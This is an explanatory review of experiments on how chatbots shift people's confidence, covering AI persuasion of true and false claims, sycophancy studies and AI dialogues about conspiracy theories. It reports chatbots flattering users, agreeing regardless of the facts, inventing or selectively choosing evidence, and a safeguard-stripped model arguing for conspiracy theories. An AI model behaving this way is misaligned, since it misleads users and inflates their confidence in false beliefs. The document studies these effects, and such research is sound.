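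Jones and colleagues also pooled the conversations in all four experiments where the truth of the claim did not depend on the adviser's record. The AI persuaded people of 81% of true claims and 71% of false ones. The advantage for true claims was about 1 percentage point among people who started at 50% confidence and about 17 points among those who started at 90%.

Part of the advantage may come from the AI giving up on the answer it was assigned to defend. It did this in 8% of the conversations where the answer was false, and in only one of 1,467 where it was true. It gave up in over half of its attempts on a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The AI had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, when the right answer is day 9. Without the conversations in which the AI gave up, the pooled advantage falls just short of significance.

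True claims had no advantage when the AI gave hints without reasons, so their advantage probably comes from the arguments. But spotting a bad argument did not make people warier of the AI. In the third experiment, among people who talked to the AI without feedback, it persuaded them in 81% of early disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. The people who had resisted its false claims were still as easy to persuade in the final conversation as those who had heard only true ones. The researchers suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

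Self-rated knowledge of the subject did not protect people either, but those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat more resistant.

### What happened to calibration

The experiments measured persuasion rather than calibration, but the published averages are enough for a rough calculation. On the study's scale, 0% confidence means that the person has no idea which of the two answers is right, which is a 50% chance of being right. A confidence of *c* therefore corresponds to a probability of

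(1 + *c*)/2

The researchers' chance baseline fits this reading, since (1 − *c*)/2 is then the probability that the person gives to being wrong.

In the final conversation of the first experiment, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, which converts to probabilities of 60.5% and 88%. Accuracy went from 51% to 47%, so overconfidence rose from about 10 points to 41. The AI persuaded about four in five people to change their first answer, but accuracy changed little because roughly as many gave up a right answer as gave up a wrong one.

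This is a striking result, but it comes from unusual conditions. The AI's instructions were to persuade people, and it was wrong about half the time. Each person had also been especially unsure about the final question, so their confidence would probably have risen somewhat on a second try even without an adviser, through regression to the mean. The same calculation for the other conversations gives a very different picture:

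| Conversations | Confidence, before and after | Share right, before and after | Calculated overconfidence in points, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, first four | 91%, 86% | 50%, 58% | 46, 35 |
| Experiment 1, final | 21%, 76% | 51%, 47% | 10, 41 |
| Experiment 3, first four | 87%, 81% | 50%, 54% | 44, 37 |
| Experiment 3, final | 95%, 81% | 100%, 71% | −3, 20 |
| Experiment 4, first four | 89%, 85% | 50%, 69% | 45, 24 |
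| Experiment 4, final | 90%, 78% | 50%, 61% | 45, 28 |

The figures for the third experiment include people who saw only hints, and those for the fourth include people with human advisers.

In the final conversations of the first and fourth experiments, the adviser always disagreed and was right about half the time. Overconfidence rose by about 31 points in the first experiment and fell by 17 in the fourth. The experiments differed in several ways, most obviously in how overconfident people were at the start. In the fourth, people were nearly certain of answers that were right only half the time, so contradicting them could hardly make them more confident. Researchers could make much the same adviser look good or bad for calibration by choosing different questions.

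The final question in the third experiment shows that calibration can also get worse when people become less confident. The researchers picked this question because everyone had initially answered it correctly. Participants' confidence then fell, but their accuracy fell further.

Some participants may have used the confidence scale differently, taking "60%" to mean a 60% chance of being right. On that reading, people in the final conversation of the first experiment went from 30 points underconfident to 29 points overconfident, an even larger rise. The conversion above is probably closer to what people meant, since someone who thinks their answer has a 21% chance of being right should choose the other one. Averages aren't enough to calculate a Brier score or to tell whether people were more confident when they were right, but the researchers have released their data, so others could do both.

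The final conversations also don't cover cases where the adviser agrees with the user. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that advice matching a person's first opinion can worsen their overconfidence.

### Judging an adviser without feedback

Earlier research was more encouraging. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people guessing the dates of historical events could tell good advice from poor advice without ever learning the right dates. The advisers gave a date and a range. A range of 900 years or a date that is obviously centuries off suggests that the adviser doesn't know, and a good guess can jog a person's memory. A choice between two answers gives fewer clues like these, and a chatbot can make a bad answer sound reasonable by explaining it well.

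*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2020) found that people can also learn how accurate an adviser is from how often the adviser agrees with them. In its first experiment, 46 people judged hundreds of times which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four virtual advisers who were right either 80% or 60% of the time. Only half the people got feedback after each answer, but both groups followed the more accurate advisers more.

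The explanation is partly arithmetic. If a person is right a share *a* of the time, an adviser is right a share *b* of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a two-choice question with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The participants were right about 70% of the time, so they would agree with the better advisers on 62% of trials and with the worse ones on 54%. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people also give more weight to agreement when they are sure of their own answer, which makes agreement a better clue to how reliable an adviser is.

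The same formula suggests why this didn't work in the AI experiments. If *a* is 50%, the probability of agreement is 50% whatever *b* is, so a perfect adviser and a useless one agree with the person equally often. Jones and colleagues' participants were right about half the time. Even if the researchers hadn't fixed how often the AI agreed, participants couldn't have judged its reliability by counting agreements. Giving more weight to confident answers would hardly have helped, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

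People can therefore use their own judgement to check an adviser only on subjects where that judgement is fairly good. This is a particular problem with chatbots, because people often ask them about unfamiliar subjects.

Advisers who agree with people can also mislead them. In a second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied how often advisers agreed with people independently of how often the advisers were right. Without feedback, people rated the advisers who agreed more often as more competent. Their ratings did not reflect accuracy, though accuracy had a small effect on whose advice they followed. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) let people choose their adviser. People who got feedback overwhelmingly chose accurate advisers. When people estimated dates without feedback, they preferred advisers who agreed with them but showed no such preference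 for accurate ones.

### How often everyday use supplies feedback

Jones and colleagues argue that prompt, clear feedback on a chatbot's answers is rare outside experiments. People may not find out for years whether financial or dietary advice was good. If a job application fails, the chatbot's help may or may not have been the reason. Many questions about history, politics or relationships never get a definite answer.

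These are sensible reasons, but the researchers did not measure how often people get feedback, which must vary a great deal by task. A programmer can run the chatbot's code and see at once whether it works. The programmer may form an accurate view of the chatbot's programming ability and then apply it to medical questions, where it may not hold.

Real chatbots also differ much less in accuracy than the advisers in these experiments, which were always right, always wrong or right half the time. Suppose one chatbot is right 90% of the time and another 70%, and a user finds out the truth about one answer in ten. After 100 questions, the user has checked ten answers. On average, those ten include one error if the user has the better chatbot, or three if they have the worse one. But there is a 15% chance that the worse chatbot has made at most one error in those ten answers, and a 26% chance that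 the better one has made at least two. A user could easily ask questions for months without learning which chatbot they had.

The experiment's feedback was also certain to be correct, because the researchers who gave it knew the answers. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer at home may use a web search or a second chatbot, either of which can be wrong.

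## Chatbots that agree with the user

The AI that Jones and colleagues tested agreed with people no more often than it disagreed, but ordinary chatbots are more agreeable. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the facts. One likely cause is that developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people often rate agreement highly. Sycophancy is a particular problem for calibration because the chatbot's answers depend on what the user already believes, so users can mistake a repetition of their own opinion for new evidence.

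### A guessing game with numbers

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the sequence 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sequences. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would typically try 8-10-12, which fitted. The rule was "increasing numbers", so trying only sequences that fitted the guess could never reveal that it was too narrow.

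In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had a chatbot supply the sequences instead. All 557 participants started with 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers are even. After each of three sequences, participants stated their best guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct.

The researchers predicted the result from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Write *h* for a possible rule, *p*(*h*) for the probability the user gives it, and *d* for a new example. The user should then believe

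*p*(*h* | *d*) ∝ *p*(*d* | *h*) *p*(*h*)

In words, each rule gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the example. This works if the chatbot draws its examples from the true rule. A sycophantic chatbot draws them from the user's stated guess, *h*\*, and the user, who doesn't know this, updates as if they were independent evidence. If users name each rule as often as their own beliefs imply, the examples turn up exactly as often as they already expected. On average, their beliefs then go nowhere:

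E[*p*(*h* | *d*)] = *p*(*h*)

Suppose there are only two candidate rules, the true one ("even numbers") and a narrower one ("even numbers going up by 2"), and that one in ten examples of the true rule goes up by 2. A hundred users each give the narrower rule an 80% chance. Eighty of them name that rule to the chatbot, and the other twenty name the true one.

With a sycophantic chatbot, all eighty see something like 8-10-12, and so do two of the other twenty. Those 82 people are now 97.6% sure of the narrow rule (0.8 / 0.82). The remaining 18 see something like 4-18-10, which rules it out. The group's average belief in the wrong rule is still 80%, but most members are now nearly certain of it. With a chatbot that draws from the true rule, 90 of the 100 would see a sequence that rules it out, and the average would fall to about 10%.

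The experiment had five versions of the chatbot:

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Its own choice, with instructions to praise the person | 11.8% | Shown only in a chart |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
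| Its own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The ordinary chatbot's users became more confident even though almost none of them were right.

We can roughly estimate the minimum overconfidence of the ordinary chatbot's users. Average confidence in the random group fell by 56.8 points, so it must have started at 56.8 or higher. Everyone gave their first rating after seeing only 2-4-6, so the other groups presumably started at about the same level. The ordinary chatbot's users would then have finished at least 62% confident on average, while 6% of them were right, so their overconfidence would be at least 0.56. Because confidence can't start above 100%, the random group can't have finished above 43%, and 29.5% of them were right, so their overconfidence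 was at most about 0.14.

Dropouts don't explain the gap. About 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming examples, and people who had no idea what the rule was may have been the most likely to leave. But if a similar share gave no final guess and we count them all as failures, the random group's success rate is still about a quarter.

It is less clear that the ordinary chatbot was being sycophantic. Its results were close to those of the chatbot that chose sequences to fit each person's guess, and Batista and Griffiths treat the two as statistically equivalent. But their equivalence test for discovery rates allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is more than either rate. A chatbot that continued with 8-10-12 regardless of the person's guess would also produce these results, and that would be bad for the user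 without being agreement.

Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. People using the chatbot designed to make them feel intelligent and correct discovered the rule no less often than those using the ordinary one. Sequences chosen to disprove people's guesses helped less than random ones, perhaps because they disproved only one guess at a time. In the researchers' example, a person who guesses "increases by 2" sees 2-8-14, which still goes up in equal steps and so suggests another rule that is too narrow.

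### Certainty about political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 Americans on four political topics, using four language models. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 people rated how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and rated both again. The chatbot affirmed one group's views, questioned a second group's, and had no special instructions for a third, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment extended this to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

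*What Research Says About "AI Sycophancy"* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A disagreeable chatbot reduced both, lowering extremity by 2.28 points. These changes are small, but they came from one brief conversation about subjects on which many people had already made up their minds. The researchers had expected GPT-4o without special instructions to increase extremity, but it did not do so significantly.

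The third experiment separated the effects of the facts and the validation that sycophantic chatbots give. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the person's view, while others only validated or disagreed. The extremity of people's views differed between the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable. The result for extremity fits the number game, where the examples seemed to matter more than the praise.

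None of this shows that anyone became worse calibrated. A Brier score compares a stated probability with an outcome, and "abortion should be legal" has no outcome, so a four-point rise in someone's certainty about it can't be scored. Two people can know all the same facts and be equally certain of opposite answers because they disagree about what matters.

Researchers could instead ask about the facts behind an opinion, such as whether gun deaths fell after a particular law. They would have to include questions whose answers favour each side, because a person who learned five true facts from a sycophantic chatbot would do well on a test of those five even if they now had a lopsided view of the overall evidence.

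Whatever the right policy is, the rise in certainty is still a problem, because a chatbot that would have supported the opposite opinion just as readily gives people little reason to be surer of their own. A person who knew this would give less weight to the facts it presented, but participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

The sycophantic chatbots also made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is closer to a factual error, since a short conversation about politics can't have made anyone more intelligent, though people who had underrated themselves would now be more accurate. To tell whether self-ratings became less accurate overall, researchers would need to compare them with a measure of the trait, such as an intelligence test.

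### How a perfect reasoner can be misled

A few people have come out of long chatbot conversations convinced of something bizarre. One accountant, Eugene Torres, started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, ask whether sycophancy could do this to someone who reasons perfectly. They simulated conversations about a yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. The simulated user begins at 50%, and each round has four steps:

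1. The user voices an opinion, picking a side at random according to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous takes that side 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it gives whatever best supports the opinion it has just heard, making something up if necessary. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully.
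4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level of π. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point.

In the first version, the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each reply multiplies the user's odds for the side it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the user reaches 99% confidence once one side is 12 replies ahead. With an impartial chatbot, the probability that the false side ever gets that far ahead is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%. With a fully sycophantic chatbot, half of users spiral to 99% confidence in the false side, because they are equally likely to take either side first and the chatbot then confirms it.

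Even at π = 10%, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer at every level of π. Both the false claims and the feedback loop between the user's opinion and the chatbot's replies therefore contribute to spirals.

Stopping the chatbot from lying reduces spirals but doesn't prevent them. When the user has just voiced the false belief, an impartial chatbot would give them evidence for it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that can report only true evidence chooses between two pieces, and at least one of them supports the false belief 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). With ten pieces, the figure would be over 99%. The same mechanism operated in the third political experiment, where the selection of facts moved people.

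Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how sycophantic it is. Spirals became much rarer, but when π was between 10% and 50% they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the user tended to notice the sycophancy and stop listening. Selected truths were harder to detect than invented claims, so a sycophantic chatbot limited to true statements was more dangerous for this informed user than one that could make things up.

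These results are less alarming for informed users than the title suggests. If a user's assumptions about how the chatbot works are right, a standard theorem (Ville's inequality) limits how often they can become confident in a false answer. For a user who starts at 50%, the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they thought equally likely. This is close to good calibration, though sycophancy can make the rate higher at some levels than at others. Chandra and colleagues reply, fairly, that small increases matter when a billion people use chatbots.

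For the uninformed user, most of the damage comes from the mistaken assumption that the chatbot is impartial. That user is "ideal" only in doing the arithmetic correctly. Several other assumptions also make spirals easier:

- The chatbot is the user's only source of information. Outside evidence would help, but on these settings one outside fact per reply wouldn't quite outweigh a truthful chatbot that was always sycophantic.
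- The user treats the hundredth reply as fresh evidence, as informative as the first. Real users may notice that they are hearing the same argument again.
- The user never asks for the case against their opinion.

The researchers suggest that π is about 50% to 70% for real models, citing a test by Fanous and colleagues. But as Iyer explains, that test also counted it as sycophancy when a user correctly challenged a wrong answer and the chatbot accepted the correction. The figure is therefore probably too high for this purpose.

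The simulation shows that sycophancy can cause spirals even when the user reasons without bias, but it can't show how common they are. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* calls the spiral "structurally guaranteed", but in the simulation even uninformed users with a chatbot that always agreed ended up deluded only half the time.

### Three weeks of agreement

If agreement has this effect over many conversations, people who use a sycophantic chatbot for weeks should become more and more certain. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing this, and describes it as the first longitudinal experiment on sycophantic AI. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those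 with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user was considering or had taken a questionable action, so that agreement could do some harm.

In all the groups with an AI, people's certainty in their views stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. People with the sycophantic AI were no more certain than people with the neutral one, though they were more certain than people with the challenging one. Unlike in the political experiments, the sycophantic AI did not make people rate themselves more favourably against the average person than the neutral AI did.

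Users of the sycophantic AI became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). If they also discuss their decisions less with other people, they lose a source of disagreement that might correct them, but the study did not find that they spent less time with others.

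This is some evidence against a general rise in certainty, but it doesn't show what happens to calibration. The paper reports no measure of accuracy, and most of the questions people discussed had no answer to check. Comparing an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one is also a stricter test than comparing it with a disagreeing one, as other experiments have done. Part of the gap in those experiments may come from disagreement lowering users' certainty, and using a neutral AI removes that part.

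The researchers also reset the chat history after every conversation, so the AI could not learn what each person liked to hear. Commercial chatbots, by contrast, increasingly remember their users. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored a user's political views more when they could infer those views accurately from the conversation.

### What user ratings reward

People like being agreed with, so asking them may not show developers whether a chatbot is good for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When posters on a Reddit forum asked whether they had behaved badly and the community said yes, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

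In the same paper's three experiments, with 2,405 participants, people who got agreeable answers about personal conflicts became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would use the AI again. Some described the AI as "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view.

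In the live conversations, the other AI was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to the 2025 preprint of the paper. People may therefore have preferred the agreeable AI partly because they disliked being condemned. The experiments also had no neutral AI, so they can't show how much of the difference in people's views came from one AI's approval and how much from the other's disapproval.

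Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots before choosing one to continue with. Just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

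Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared ratings with accuracy more directly. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions. On general-knowledge questions without any pressure from a user, all four versions were right 53% to 54% of the time. Then the researchers tested them on questions about common misconceptions while a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer. They also had 200 people discuss policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four:

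| Version | Right answers under pressure | Discussions after which people were less confident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 9.7% |

People rated the first version lowest. It averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and people were least satisfied with it. They also trusted it less than the version with no special instructions (3.73 against 4.26), even though it was much better at sticking to right answers. Making the chatbot more sycophantic than that version didn't raise its ratings, perhaps because the version with no special instructions was already very agreeable. It sided with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in the researchers' tests.

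This doesn't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The accuracy figures come from factual questions, while the ratings come from discussions of opinions, where no version of the chatbot could be shown to be wrong. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked its tone. A group at MIT is working on this problem. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes the group's plan to vary flattering language separately from how far the AI shifts its answer towards the user's belief, and to measure the quality of people's decisions.

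User satisfaction ratings would be a poor substitute for measuring calibration. The version that put accuracy first was the most likely to leave people less sure of themselves, though average changes in confidence did not differ significantly between versions. Losing some confidence is an improvement for an overconfident person, but a developer who chose between these chatbots on satisfaction alone would drop the accuracy-first version.

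## Belief in conspiracy theories followed for two months

The three-week study of sycophantic chatbots tracked people's certainty, but mostly on personal questions with no right answer. Conspiracy theories are usually factual claims, so researchers can check whether a change in belief brings people closer to the truth. In the first well-known experiment of this kind, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot argue against a theory that each participant believed. They asked participants about the theory again right after the conversation, ten days later and two months later.

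### An eight-minute argument

The researchers recruited Americans from an online pool of paid survey-takers. Each person described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory in one sentence, and people rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). They excluded anyone who didn't describe an actual conspiracy theory, rated theirs below 50 or thought the summary was inaccurate. The remaining 774 people started with an average confidence of about 84.

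About 60% of them then discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their rating and reasons and told to talk them out of it. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The control group had a similar conversation about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. The researchers had selected people with high ratings, so they needed this group to account for regression to the mean.

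Belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. About 27% of the first group ended below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. A second experiment with 1,553 people found a difference of 12.3 points. Across both experiments, even people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview lowered their belief by about 6 points more than the control group.

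The AI could have persuaded people by making things up, so the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to assess 128 of its claims from example conversations about 11 kinds of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true and one misleading. This is reassuring, but the sample is small, and checking claims one at a time can't show whether the AI left out evidence on the other side.

### Who came back

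People who returned after two months believed their theory no more than they had right after the conversation. The estimated change was 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 points either way.

Only 529 of the 774 people answered at two months, though, so about 32% were missing. If all of them had gone back to their original belief, an effect of 16.8 points would shrink to about 11.5. Costello and colleagues write that 14% missed the follow-up and that the effect would still be 12.7 points under the same assumption, but 14% is close to the dropout they report at ten days (about 16%).

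That would still be a large effect, and the assumption is probably too pessimistic. Dropout was almost the same in both groups, and the people who left the dialogue group had started with about the same beliefs as those who stayed.

The immediate effect is smaller for some beliefs. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), an independent team, found that belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19 fell by 7.9 points more than in the control group. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tested the belief that fraud changed the result of the 2020 American election. Evidence-based conversations lowered it by about 2.5 to 5 points more than the comparison conversations, depending on the experiment and the analysis. In the 2024 experiments, belief fell by about 11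 points among people who had themselves named election fraud as their theory.

### What changes people's minds

*Just the Facts*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), changes one feature of the conversation at a time to find what lowers belief. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, and the second had 903 and used GPT-5.2. The table shows how far belief fell by the end of the session.

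| Version | Average fall in belief, in points |
| --- | --- |
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
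| Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| One written message tailored to the person | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

In the second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the standard dialogue. A single message had an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, so most of the change doesn't depend on back-and-forth conversation. But *Just the Facts* measured belief only on the day of the experiment, so it can't show whether the effect of one message lasts as long as that of a dialogue.

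Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. Smaller influences could have gone unnoticed, because the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect. The version without facts also differed in other ways, because when the AI couldn't use evidence, it told more stories and asked people to think about those the events had hurt, which may have put some people off.

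The control group in the 2024 experiments had also written down their reasons, so that step can't explain the difference between the groups. This matters because *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks to diminish conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024) found that people tend to become less convinced when they simply think through their reasons and reservations.

Deference to a machine also doesn't seem to explain the effect. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), found a similar effect when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Ballot and colleagues found a larger effect when they presented the chatbot as a person, with belief falling 13.8 points more than in the control group. But they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human and who may have been harder to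 persuade.

### From belief to calibration

People rate how confident they are that a statement is true, so it is reasonable to read the rating as a probability. If the theory is false, someone who goes from 80% to 66%, about the average change in the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, cuts their squared error from 0.64 to about 0.44. This is a big improvement, but an answer of 50% would lower the error further, to 0.25.

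The change in average belief doesn't exactly determine the change in the group's average Brier score, because some people moved a long way and others hardly at all. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, average belief after the standard dialogue fell from 80.5 to 69.6, while the standard deviation rose from 15.6 to 24.6. If every theory was false, the group's Brier score fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Calculating it from the averages alone would exaggerate the improvement, giving a fall from 0.65 to 0.48.

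The larger problem is that any loss of confidence in a false claim improves the score, whatever the reason. Suppose two people are each 80% sure of ten claims, five true and five false. After talking to a chatbot, one becomes less sure of only the false claims, and the other becomes less sure of all ten.

| | Before | Doubts only the false claims | Doubts everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in the false claims | 80% | 66% | 66% |
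| Belief in the true claims | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| Brier score, false claims only | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Brier score, all ten claims | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Gap between belief in true and false claims | 0 points | 14 points | 0 points |

A test with only false claims can't distinguish these two people. With true claims included, the first person's score improves more. The second person's score also improves because they really are less overconfident, but they still can't tell which claims are true. Lowering confidence from 80% to 66% on every claim improves the average score unless more than 73% of the claims are true. Researchers therefore need to include true claims and report discernment, the last row of the table, separately from the Brier score.

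### Tests that included true conspiracies

Some conspiracies really happened. In the MK Ultra project, for example, the CIA experimented on people without their knowledge. A few participants in the second 2024 experiment named a true conspiracy as their theory. The Star, in *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024), reported that the chatbot could not talk people out of these.

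The evidence for that is thin. Only 1.2% of participants, about 19 people, named a true conspiracy, and they were split between the dialogue and control groups. Belief in the dialogue group rose by an estimated 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. Costello and colleagues also report that this effect differed significantly from the effect on other theories, with an interval of 8 to 33 points for the difference. This interval deserves little weight because it is oddly narrower than the first, though it depends on the same few people.

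The less extreme cases give somewhat better evidence. The dialogue lowered belief in the most implausible theories by 16.3 points. For theories that GPT-4 Turbo rated as fairly plausible, belief fell by 5.5 points, which was not statistically significant. We would expect this difference if the effect depended on the strength of the evidence. But the AI may have argued less forcefully against the more plausible theories, so the difference doesn't show that people judged the arguments well.

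The first 2024 experiment tested discernment most directly. Before and after the conversation, people rated their belief in 15 popular conspiracy theories that the researchers treated as false and three that were true. The gap between belief in the true and false theories grew by 1.5 points more in the dialogue group than in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance.

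A rough calculation suggests that the dialogue also made people doubt the true conspiracies. Average belief in the popular false theories, excluding any the person had discussed, fell by 3.1 points in the dialogue group and rose by 1.6 in the control group, a difference of 4.7. If discernment improved by only 1.5 points, belief in the true ones must have fallen by about 3 points relative to the control group. These figures come from separate analyses, so the estimate could be well off, but the dialogue seems to have made people more doubtful in general and only slightly more discerning.

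Research without AI shows this is a realistic concern. In *True discernment or blind scepticism?*, O'Mahony, Murphy and Linehan (2024) tested four ways of making people more critical of conspiracy theories, in two studies with 1,766 people. "Inoculation", which prepares people to resist misleading arguments, made them less likely to believe new implausible theories but no better at assessing new plausible ones. Only an exercise that warned against rejecting every conspiracy theory made people better at critically assessing both kinds. O'Mahony said in University College Cork's announcement that the usual techniques "may be merely encouraging blind rejection of all conspiracy theories".

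The problem is harder when nobody yet knows what is true. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran the dialogues within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People's belief in their own theories fell about 7 points more than it did in the control group. In the Trump conversations the AI had few facts to offer, so it relied more on urging caution while little was known. That advice is sensible, but it applies equally to a conspiracy theory that later turns out to be right.

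The researchers also asked people about a later event, with mixed results. Two months after the Trump experiment, people in the dialogue group had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden from most people. About a month after the Kirk experiment, the dialogue made no significant difference to conspiracy beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan, though it lowered belief in general conspiracy statements by 3.3 points. These measures treat less suspicion as success, so they can't show whether people had become better at judging when suspicion is justified. Skill at judging new claims has to be tested separately, and *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) reports no lasting improvement in it.

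### The same method in the other direction

There are good reasons to read the 2024 result optimistically. Many psychologists had thought that believers in conspiracy theories hardly respond to evidence, yet a few minutes of relevant facts changed many of their minds for at least two months. But the researchers chose which side the AI would argue, and nearly all the beliefs it argued against were false.

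In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) randomly varied whether an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory the participant had named. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, with a starting belief between 25 and 75. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

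| AI model and instructions | Rise in belief when told to argue for the theory | Fall in belief when told to argue against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, allowed to invent evidence | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

If a theory is false and someone starts out 55% confident in it, the changes in the first row raise their squared error from 0.30 to 0.47 when the AI argues for the theory and lower it to 0.18 when the AI argues against it. On average, people were about as easy to mislead as to correct. One sign that the truth had an advantage was that 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

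Telling the AI to be accurate reduced its power to mislead by about two-thirds, partly because it sometimes refused to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it could still raise belief by choosing true but misleading facts, as the truthful chatbot did in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. The 127 true claims in the 2024 fact-check are therefore only limited evidence that the AI didn't mislead people.

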